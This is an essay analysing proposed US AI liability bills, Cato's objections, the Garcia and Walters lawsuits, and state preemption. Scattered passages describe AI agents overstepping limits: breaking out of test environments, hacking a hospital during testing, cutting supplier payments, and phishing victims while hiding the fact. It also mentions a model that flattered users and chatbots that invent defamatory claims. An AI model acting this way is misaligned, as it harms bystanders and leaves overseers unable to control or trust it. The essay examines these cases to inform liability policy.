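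The last of the four claims, strict liability, could displace the first. The bill requires a plaintiff to prove an alternative design when claiming that the developer was careless, but does not clearly require this when claiming that the product was unreasonably dangerous. A plaintiff who cannot describe a safer design would have reason to bring the strict liability claim instead, though a court might read a similar requirement into it.

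Deployers would face much less liability under the bill. A deployer would be liable as a developer if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it. Otherwise, a court would have to dismiss the deployer from the case as long as the developer was also a defendant and able to pay. If the developer were insolvent or beyond the court's reach, the deployer would be liable in its place and could try to recover the money later. This helps victims, who would not have to work out which company in a chain of suppliers was responsible. But the rule does not follow the least-cost-avoider principle. In the first row of the table, a brokerage that used the model as intended could leave a product liability suit even though its compliance officer could have prevented the harm for $5,000. The brokerage would still have to obey securities law, but deployers in less regulated industries might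 have less reason to take care.

The bill is also very broad. It defines AI systems to include software that uses any "algorithmic or computational methods" to help with predictions, recommendations or decisions, which could cover a route planner. It has no exemption for small developers. It would apply to suits filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. This raises concerns about fairness and due process, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems*. The bill would set minimum federal standards, so states could add stronger protections and developers would not get a single national standard.

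The AI LEAD Act does not mention Section 230, so a chatbot company might still use it to defeat some of these new claims if a court accepted the search-engine reading. Rowe's claim over the invented conviction would probably survive that defence, and the bill would cover the injury to her reputation. But she might be unable to rely on strict liability. The First Amendment requires some fault in defamation cases about matters of public concern, and a court could apply the same rule to a product claim based on false words.

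PRIA listed three cosponsors by August 2026, including Hawley, and no votes on the bill.

### Blackburn's draft and Cato's response

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, included the same four kinds of claim in the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, a discussion draft she published in March 2026. Her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section* describes them in nearly the same words as the Durbin–Hawley summary, with the same plaintiffs and the same treatment of deployers. The draft would also place a duty of care on AI developers to "prevent and mitigate foreseeable harm to users." Her office's summary does not explain who could enforce that duty or what they would have to prove. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*, the bill would end Section 230 two years after becoming law.

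*America Needs One Rulebook for Artificial Intelligence* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2026) argues that airlines, restaurants and makers of coffee pots owe their customers a duty of care, and that large technology companies are the one exception. This exaggerates the exception, since *Lemmon* allowed a negligence suit against Snap to go ahead. Blackburn's promise of a single rulebook is also hard to reconcile with the draft, which would keep generally applicable state laws in place and let states add stronger protections.

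Kevin Frazier and Jennifer Huddleston responded in a post for the Cato Institute two days after Blackburn published the draft. They object that a duty of care is too vague for a technology that changes quickly and is nondeterministic, meaning a model can respond differently to the same prompt. Developers would never be sure that their methods satisfied the latest court decision. They also argue that companies discover some problems only after releasing a model. They give the example of an OpenAI model that flattered its users excessively, which the company corrected after users noticed. They think that under Blackburn's draft, companies like OpenAI would have to delay one release after another while Chinese competitors went ahead.

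Nondeterminism is a weaker objection than it sounds, because a developer can run the same dangerous prompt thousands of times and count the bad answers. Similarly, a drug maker can measure how many patients suffer a side effect without being able to predict which ones will. The duty in Blackburn's draft also covers only foreseeable harm, and a quick correction after release would count as mitigation. The OpenAI example does not clearly support Cato's argument. The company wrote in May 2025 that some expert testers had said before release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A duty of care might have required OpenAI to give that warning more attention, without requiring it to foresee everything.

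The complaint about vagueness is harder to answer. Until courts have decided many cases, developers will have to guess what a jury will consider reasonable, and some will hold back useful products as a result. Other industries have long faced the same uncertainty, but their products don't usually change every few months.

Frazier and Huddleston also oppose the product claims. They say training a model is unlike designing a car, because a model will sometimes behave in ways its developer could not have known about. This is a good argument against strict liability, and the AI LEAD Act makes the problem worse by defining a product's design to include "unexpected skills or behaviors." But the argument doesn't work well against the bill's design claim, which would require a plaintiff to show that the risk was foreseeable and that a better design was available.

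Cato's scholars accept that labs should be accountable for knowingly releasing flawed tools, and think existing law probably allows this. But a rule that held companies liable only for flaws they knew about would reward them for testing less, much as *Cubby v. CompuServe* rewarded CompuServe for not reviewing what it carried. Negligence avoids this because it also covers flaws the company should have known about.

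Finally, they object that the product claims would make developers pay for users' choices. Supporters of liability reply that users cannot change how a model works. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, writes in a model bill that the developers of the most powerful models have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data, test results and controls that determine whether a model is safe. It concludes that these developers are "best positioned to prevent harm." In a summary of a separate proposal, the Future of Life Institute (2026) argues that strict liability would give developers a powerful incentive to make models safe before release.

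This is Solowey's least-cost-avoider argument with different facts, and it fits the second row of the table. If a model invents financial records or encourages a teenager's suicidal thoughts, the developer can change the model and the user can't. But the change may still be expensive, even if nobody else can make it. A developer may have no affordable way to stop a determined fraudster who disguises each request, while the fraudster could prevent the harm at no cost by not committing the fraud. Other people can also sometimes change the model, because when a developer publishes its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), others can retrain it. The AI LEAD Act partly addresses this by protecting the developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by somebody else's substantial modification.

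Frazier and Huddleston's best argument is that lawyers will use the private right of action against small companies that cannot afford to defend themselves. They would prefer to leave enforcement to state attorneys general. The defence costs in Engine's survey make this a reasonable fear, and neither the AI LEAD Act nor the summary of Blackburn's draft contains an exemption for small firms. But attorneys general don't have the staff to pursue every injury, so some victims would get nothing. Limiting the new claims to the largest developers would answer much of the objection while still letting victims sue those developers.

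### Harm that no user chose

Solowey's article and the Cato post rely heavily on the idea that a user is responsible for the violation. That idea does not work when an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, does something nobody asked it to do.

Two proposals from late 2026 concern this kind of case. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, has drafted a CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). Democratic Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy are working on the SAFE AI Act, which would also let government evaluators test models inside AI companies. (Senator Warner has announced an unrelated bill with the same short name, about AI-generated sexual abuse images.) In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping,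 Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complains that companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other companies.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the SAFE AI Act draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Most of the bill's measures would not take effect for 18 months. Like the AI LEAD Act, it would let states adopt stronger rules.

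Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers to finish a task while its developer is testing it. The hospital has no contract with the developer and no practical way to make the agent safer. No user chose the attack, and no brokerage with a compliance team stands between the developer and the hospital. The developer is almost certainly the least-cost avoider, so Solowey's own principle supports making it pay. Frazier and Huddleston could object that the behaviour was unpredictable, but unpredictability is a reason to restrict what the agent can access during a test, and only the developer can do that.

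The case for developer liability is weaker once a customer is running the agent. A company might give an agent access to its bank account, tell it to cut costs, and then find that it has stopped paying suppliers. Neither the developer nor the customer intended this, but the customer could easily have prevented it by requiring a manager to approve large changes. If the developer had to pay for every unintended action, the customer would have less reason to require that approval.

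## Existing law as the alternative

Cato's scholars do not want AI companies to be immune from every lawsuit. They want courts and agencies to start with the laws they already have. In a post for the Cato Institute in November 2023, soon after President Biden signed an executive order on AI, Huddleston proposed four principles for what she calls a light-touch approach:

- find out which existing rules already apply to AI, including rules that obstruct useful applications, before writing new ones;
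- use federal law to prevent a patchwork of conflicting state AI rules;
- teach people about AI and the media instead of regulating misinformation;
- set limits on the government's own use of AI to protect civil liberties, and remove barriers to its beneficial uses.

The first principle matters most for liability. Huddleston regards AI as a tool that people use for good or ill, and thinks existing law probably already covers many of the main concerns, such as fraud and discrimination. Enforcement should focus on "the malicious actor, which in most cases will not be the technology itself." Legislators could then look for significant harms that existing law does not cover.

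In a statement on proposals to label AI products, Huddleston sets a much higher bar for new rules, which she wants aimed at harms or applications that are "certain or highly likely to be catastrophic or irreversible." This is too demanding, because it would exclude a one-in-twenty chance that a dam will collapse and kill thousands of people, a risk that few people living below the dam would accept. The statement ends with a looser test, under which legislators could write narrow rules for any harm that existing law doesn't address.

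### What existing law covers

Defamation, negligence and product liability also apply to AI. These hypothetical cases show who would probably have to answer for the harm.

| Existing law | Harm | Likely defendant |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | A criminal clones a woman's voice and persuades her father to send money | The criminal |
| Discrimination | A bank's AI model turns down loan applicants because of their race | The bank |
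| Defamation | A chatbot invents a fraud conviction for Dr. Rowe, the dentist | The chatbot company |
| Negligence | An AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers during a test with poor safeguards | The developer |
| Product liability | A badly designed companion app injures a child | The developer |

Only the voice-cloning case clearly involves the kind of malicious user Huddleston has in mind. In the other cases, the defendant is a company that built or deployed the system and may not have meant any harm.

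Inserra (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Regulation Threatens Free Expression*, puts enforcement of existing law first on a list of "soft law" measures, or flexible alternatives to new regulation. The others are social norms and best practices, competition, third-party certification, and education. He points out that prosecutors can still pursue a scammer who uses AI, and he names nine federal bodies that claim or exercise authority over AI products, including the Food and Drug Administration and the Federal Trade Commission.

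That list is less reassuring than it looks, partly because one of the nine, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, mainly develops voluntary standards. Inserra warns in the same paper that agencies could use their enforcement powers to coerce AI developers into settlements. He needs to explain which uses of those powers he would accept, because existing law does little unless somebody enforces it. The rest of his list might prevent some injuries but would not compensate anyone for them.

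Frazier and Huddleston took much the same view in March 2026, arguing that existing law probably lets courts hold AI labs accountable for knowingly releasing flawed tools. Two lawsuits show how far existing law goes beyond that.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months in intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its two founders and Google under ordinary Florida law, not under any statute about AI.

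In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. At that stage, the judge had to assume that her allegations were true.

On negligence, the judge saw no support for Garcia's theory that the company had a special relationship with her son. But Florida law also imposes a duty on anyone who creates a "generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and can control it. The judge found that Garcia had adequately alleged such a duty, because the defendants released the app to the public despite knowing its risks.

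Product liability was harder to apply, because courts do not usually treat ideas or words as products. Judges have rejected product liability claims over violent video games and *Dungeons & Dragons* books. The Florida judge therefore separated the app's design from the ideas its characters expressed. Garcia could sue over the lack of age checks and reporting tools, users' inability to exclude indecent content, and the programming that made characters stammer and appear to type.

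This line will be hard to apply. A stammer is both a design choice by the company and part of what the character expresses. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were "only possible because of the alleged design defects," but a plaintiff could say the same about almost anything a chatbot writes.

Garcia could also pursue claims that the company failed to warn of the dangers and deceived users with characters that insisted they were real people. The judge let her sue Google as an alleged component supplier and for allegedly helping Character Technologies while knowing the app was defective. The judge dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

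The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. The judge agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' right to receive speech, but she was not prepared to hold "at this stage" that a chatbot's output is speech. She relied on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's question in *Moody v. NetChoice* about whether any human has made an expressive choice when a company leaves a decision to a large language model.

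The free-speech group FIRE complains in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* that the judge gave the First Amendment only cursory analysis. The American Enterprise Institute's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also criticizes the ruling. Another court could well decide that chatbot output is speech, since people read it for the ideas and information it contains. Claims about what the characters said would then be much harder to win, but a claim about missing age checks might survive.

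No higher court resolved the question, because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the suit. Duffy reports in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* that the defendants also settled four other cases.

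A settlement can compensate a family, but it doesn't establish what the law requires of other companies, which helps explain why some advocates still want a statute. In *It's Time for Accountability* (November 30, 2026), Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for chatbot companies to have a legal duty of care. More court rulings may come from Florida, whose attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. Calvert (2026), in *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, expects other plaintiffs to use that suit as a model. Frazier and Huddleston have said they prefer enforcement by attorneys general to private suits, so the Florida case is closer to the kind they would accept.

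*Garcia* is a problem for Cato's scholars because it suggests that existing law may already do much of what they oppose in the AI LEAD Act and Blackburn's draft. Florida courts apply strict liability to defective products. The duty the judge recognised in *Garcia* is close to the duty of care in Blackburn's draft, so if that duty is too vague for AI, ordinary negligence law is too.

Frazier and Huddleston could reply that courts decide one case at a time, based on evidence, and that appeals courts can correct mistakes. The AI LEAD Act would change the law for a very wide range of software all at once. These are good reasons to prefer the courts to a broad, sudden change in the law, but they do not show that a developer should escape liability for a foreseeable harm.

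Huddleston's advice to pursue the malicious actor does not help in a case like Setzer's, because no user was trying to hurt him. Any remedy that existing law provides for such a death would require the companies behind the chatbot to pay. Under her first principle, legislators would consider filling the gap if the law provides no remedy.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

The journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a real lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, the Second Amendment Foundation. ChatGPT falsely wrote that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling the group's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia and lost in May 2025, before trial. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, sets out the court's three reasons:

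- **Meaning.** Riehl knew that ChatGPT sometimes invents things, had seen OpenAI's warnings, and realised within 90 minutes that the accusation was false. A reasonable reader in his position would not have taken it as fact.
- **Fault.** Walters offered no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. As a public figure he also had to prove actual malice, and he did not rebut an expert's testimony that OpenAI had made great efforts to reduce errors.
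- **Damages.** Walters admitted that he had suffered no actual harm.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent simply because it released a product it knew would make mistakes. The court rejected this argument because it would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company was. Frazier and Huddleston could cite the ruling as evidence that judges applying existing law can tell negligence from strict liability.

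Rowe would have a better case than Walters. She is probably not a public figure, so she might need to prove only negligence, and the person who asked about her might believe the answer and choose another dentist. But she would still need evidence of what a careful company would have done. The warnings could also count against her. Goldman observes that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, there is little point in bringing such cases. Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, doubts that courts will always give disclaimers so much weight, because people increasingly trust AI and may not check what it writes.

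Later cases have gone better for plaintiffs, although none has reached a verdict. The judge in *Starbuck v. Google* referred to "a new frontier for defamation law", but Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports that she relied on ordinary precedents at this early stage. In September 2026 a federal judge in Illinois let part of James Keene's suit against Google proceed. Keene, an author and former FBI operative, alleges that Google's AI Overviews included the false claim that he was serving a life sentence. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that he says the false claims continued until at least late September, long after he told the company about them.

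If Keene can prove this, his case is much stronger than Walters's. A company that knows about a particular falsehood and keeps publishing it cannot easily defend itself by citing its general efforts to reduce errors.

*Walters* also shows that a defendant can win under existing law and still face high costs. Although Walters conceded that he had not been harmed, OpenAI had to defend the case through depositions and expert evidence, with at least six lawyers from three firms. Engine's survey suggests that costs on that scale could be a serious problem for a start-up.

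The ruling may also disadvantage smaller companies. The court gave OpenAI credit for efforts that OpenAI's expert called industry-leading. Goldman points out that OpenAI will tend to meet the industry's standard because it largely sets it, while companies with fewer resources may fall short. This complicates Inserra's soft-law proposal. He worries that regulation will entrench the largest AI companies, but voluntary best practices could have a similar effect once judges use them to define reasonable care.

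### Whether courts are ready

Two weeks after the *Garcia* ruling, Kevin Frazier argued in AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025) that it may be premature to rely heavily on tort law to regulate AI. He reasoned that norms are still forming and that judges without technical expertise could steer the technology in directions nobody intended. He still called lawsuits like Garcia's "unquestionably warranted" and praised tort law's ability to adapt to new technology.

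Frazier is also critical of state legislatures, which were then considering most of the country's more than 1,000 AI bills. He wants Congress to stop the states from creating fifty different regimes. The article is not a statement of Cato's position. A published reply identifies Frazier as a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law and doesn't mention Cato. He later co-wrote Cato's response to Blackburn's draft.

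Frazier's argument is hard to reconcile with Huddleston's first principle, which is to rely on existing law until a gap appears. He doubts that courts should rely on it much yet. If Congress also blocked new state laws without passing its own, many injured people would have only the tort law that Frazier considers unready.

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil replies in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that uncertainty makes liability more useful, because regulators have to agree on how dangerous AI is before they can write sensible rules. Under liability, a company that believes its model is safe can release it and pay only if the model hurts someone. Weil thinks liability matters most for bystanders, who cannot protect themselves by switching to a safer chatbot.

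Weil shares some of Frazier's doubts about negligence, but for a different reason. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver could have used a lighter car. Weil expects courts to be similarly narrow with AI, asking whether a company used well-established safety methods but not whether it should have built such a system at all. He therefore prefers strict liability.

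Weil describes a user who asks an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends phishing emails, steals people's identities and hides what it did. The user is innocent, and the victims may be unable to identify a precaution the developer should have taken. A Rhode Island bill that Weil helped design would make the developer liable if the same conduct by a human would be a tort, and if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen that conduct. This is a narrow rule for a specific gap, which is roughly what Huddleston says legislators should look for.

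Weil is too confident about consistency between states. He says strict liability avoids the patchwork problem entirely, because it contains no compliance rules that could vary. But the judge in *Garcia* noted that courts disagree about whether social media platforms are products. A company could face strict liability for the same app in one state and not in another.

Weil has conceded elsewhere that current tort law does too little to deter very large harms. A company worth $10 billion can pay only about $10 billion, even if its model causes a hundred times that much damage, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it too little reason to prevent a disaster that large. Compulsory insurance or safety testing could help, and Weil suggests that federal legislation could coordinate both with liability. Huddleston's exception for catastrophic harms might leave room for such rules, but only if she relaxed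 the requirement that the harm be "highly likely".

### What Congress should leave to the states

Negligence, product liability and defamation are mostly state law, so a plan to rely on them depends on how much state law Congress preempts. Huddleston reported that at least 25 states had considered AI legislation in 2023. She wants a federal framework that prevents a disruptive patchwork of state laws but is "tailored to preserve the traditional state role." She compares this to state laws that stop cities from banning Airbnb but let them enforce noise and rubbish rules.

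She does not say whether lawsuits against AI developers belong to that traditional role. They probably should, since states have always handled injury and libel cases. In a 2024 paper, Inserra also asks Congress to preempt new state and local laws, which would leave most older tort law in place.

The White House's 2026 framework for AI legislation is broader in one respect, because it calls on Congress to stop states from holding developers liable for third parties' unlawful use of their models. This proposal resembles Solowey's objection to making AI providers liable for users' securities violations. It would not obviously have blocked the main claims in *Garcia* or *Walters*, because neither depended on a user breaking the law.

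In the difficult cases, a criminal and a careless developer both contribute to the harm. State courts sometimes hold a business liable for failing to guard against a foreseeable crime, as when a landlord ignores a broken lock. Suppose a company learns that scammers are using its voice-cloning tool, could block most of them cheaply, and does nothing. Under existing law, a jury might make the company pay part of a victim's losses. If Congress adopted the White House's proposal without an exception for negligence, the victim could recover only from the scammer, who may be overseas or have no money.

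Such a rule would override existing law and protect the company even when it was the least-cost avoider. Congress could instead preempt state laws that make developers automatically liable for their users' crimes, and still allow ordinary negligence suits. This would fit Huddleston's principles better, because it would block the most sweeping new state rules and preserve the existing law her approach relies on.
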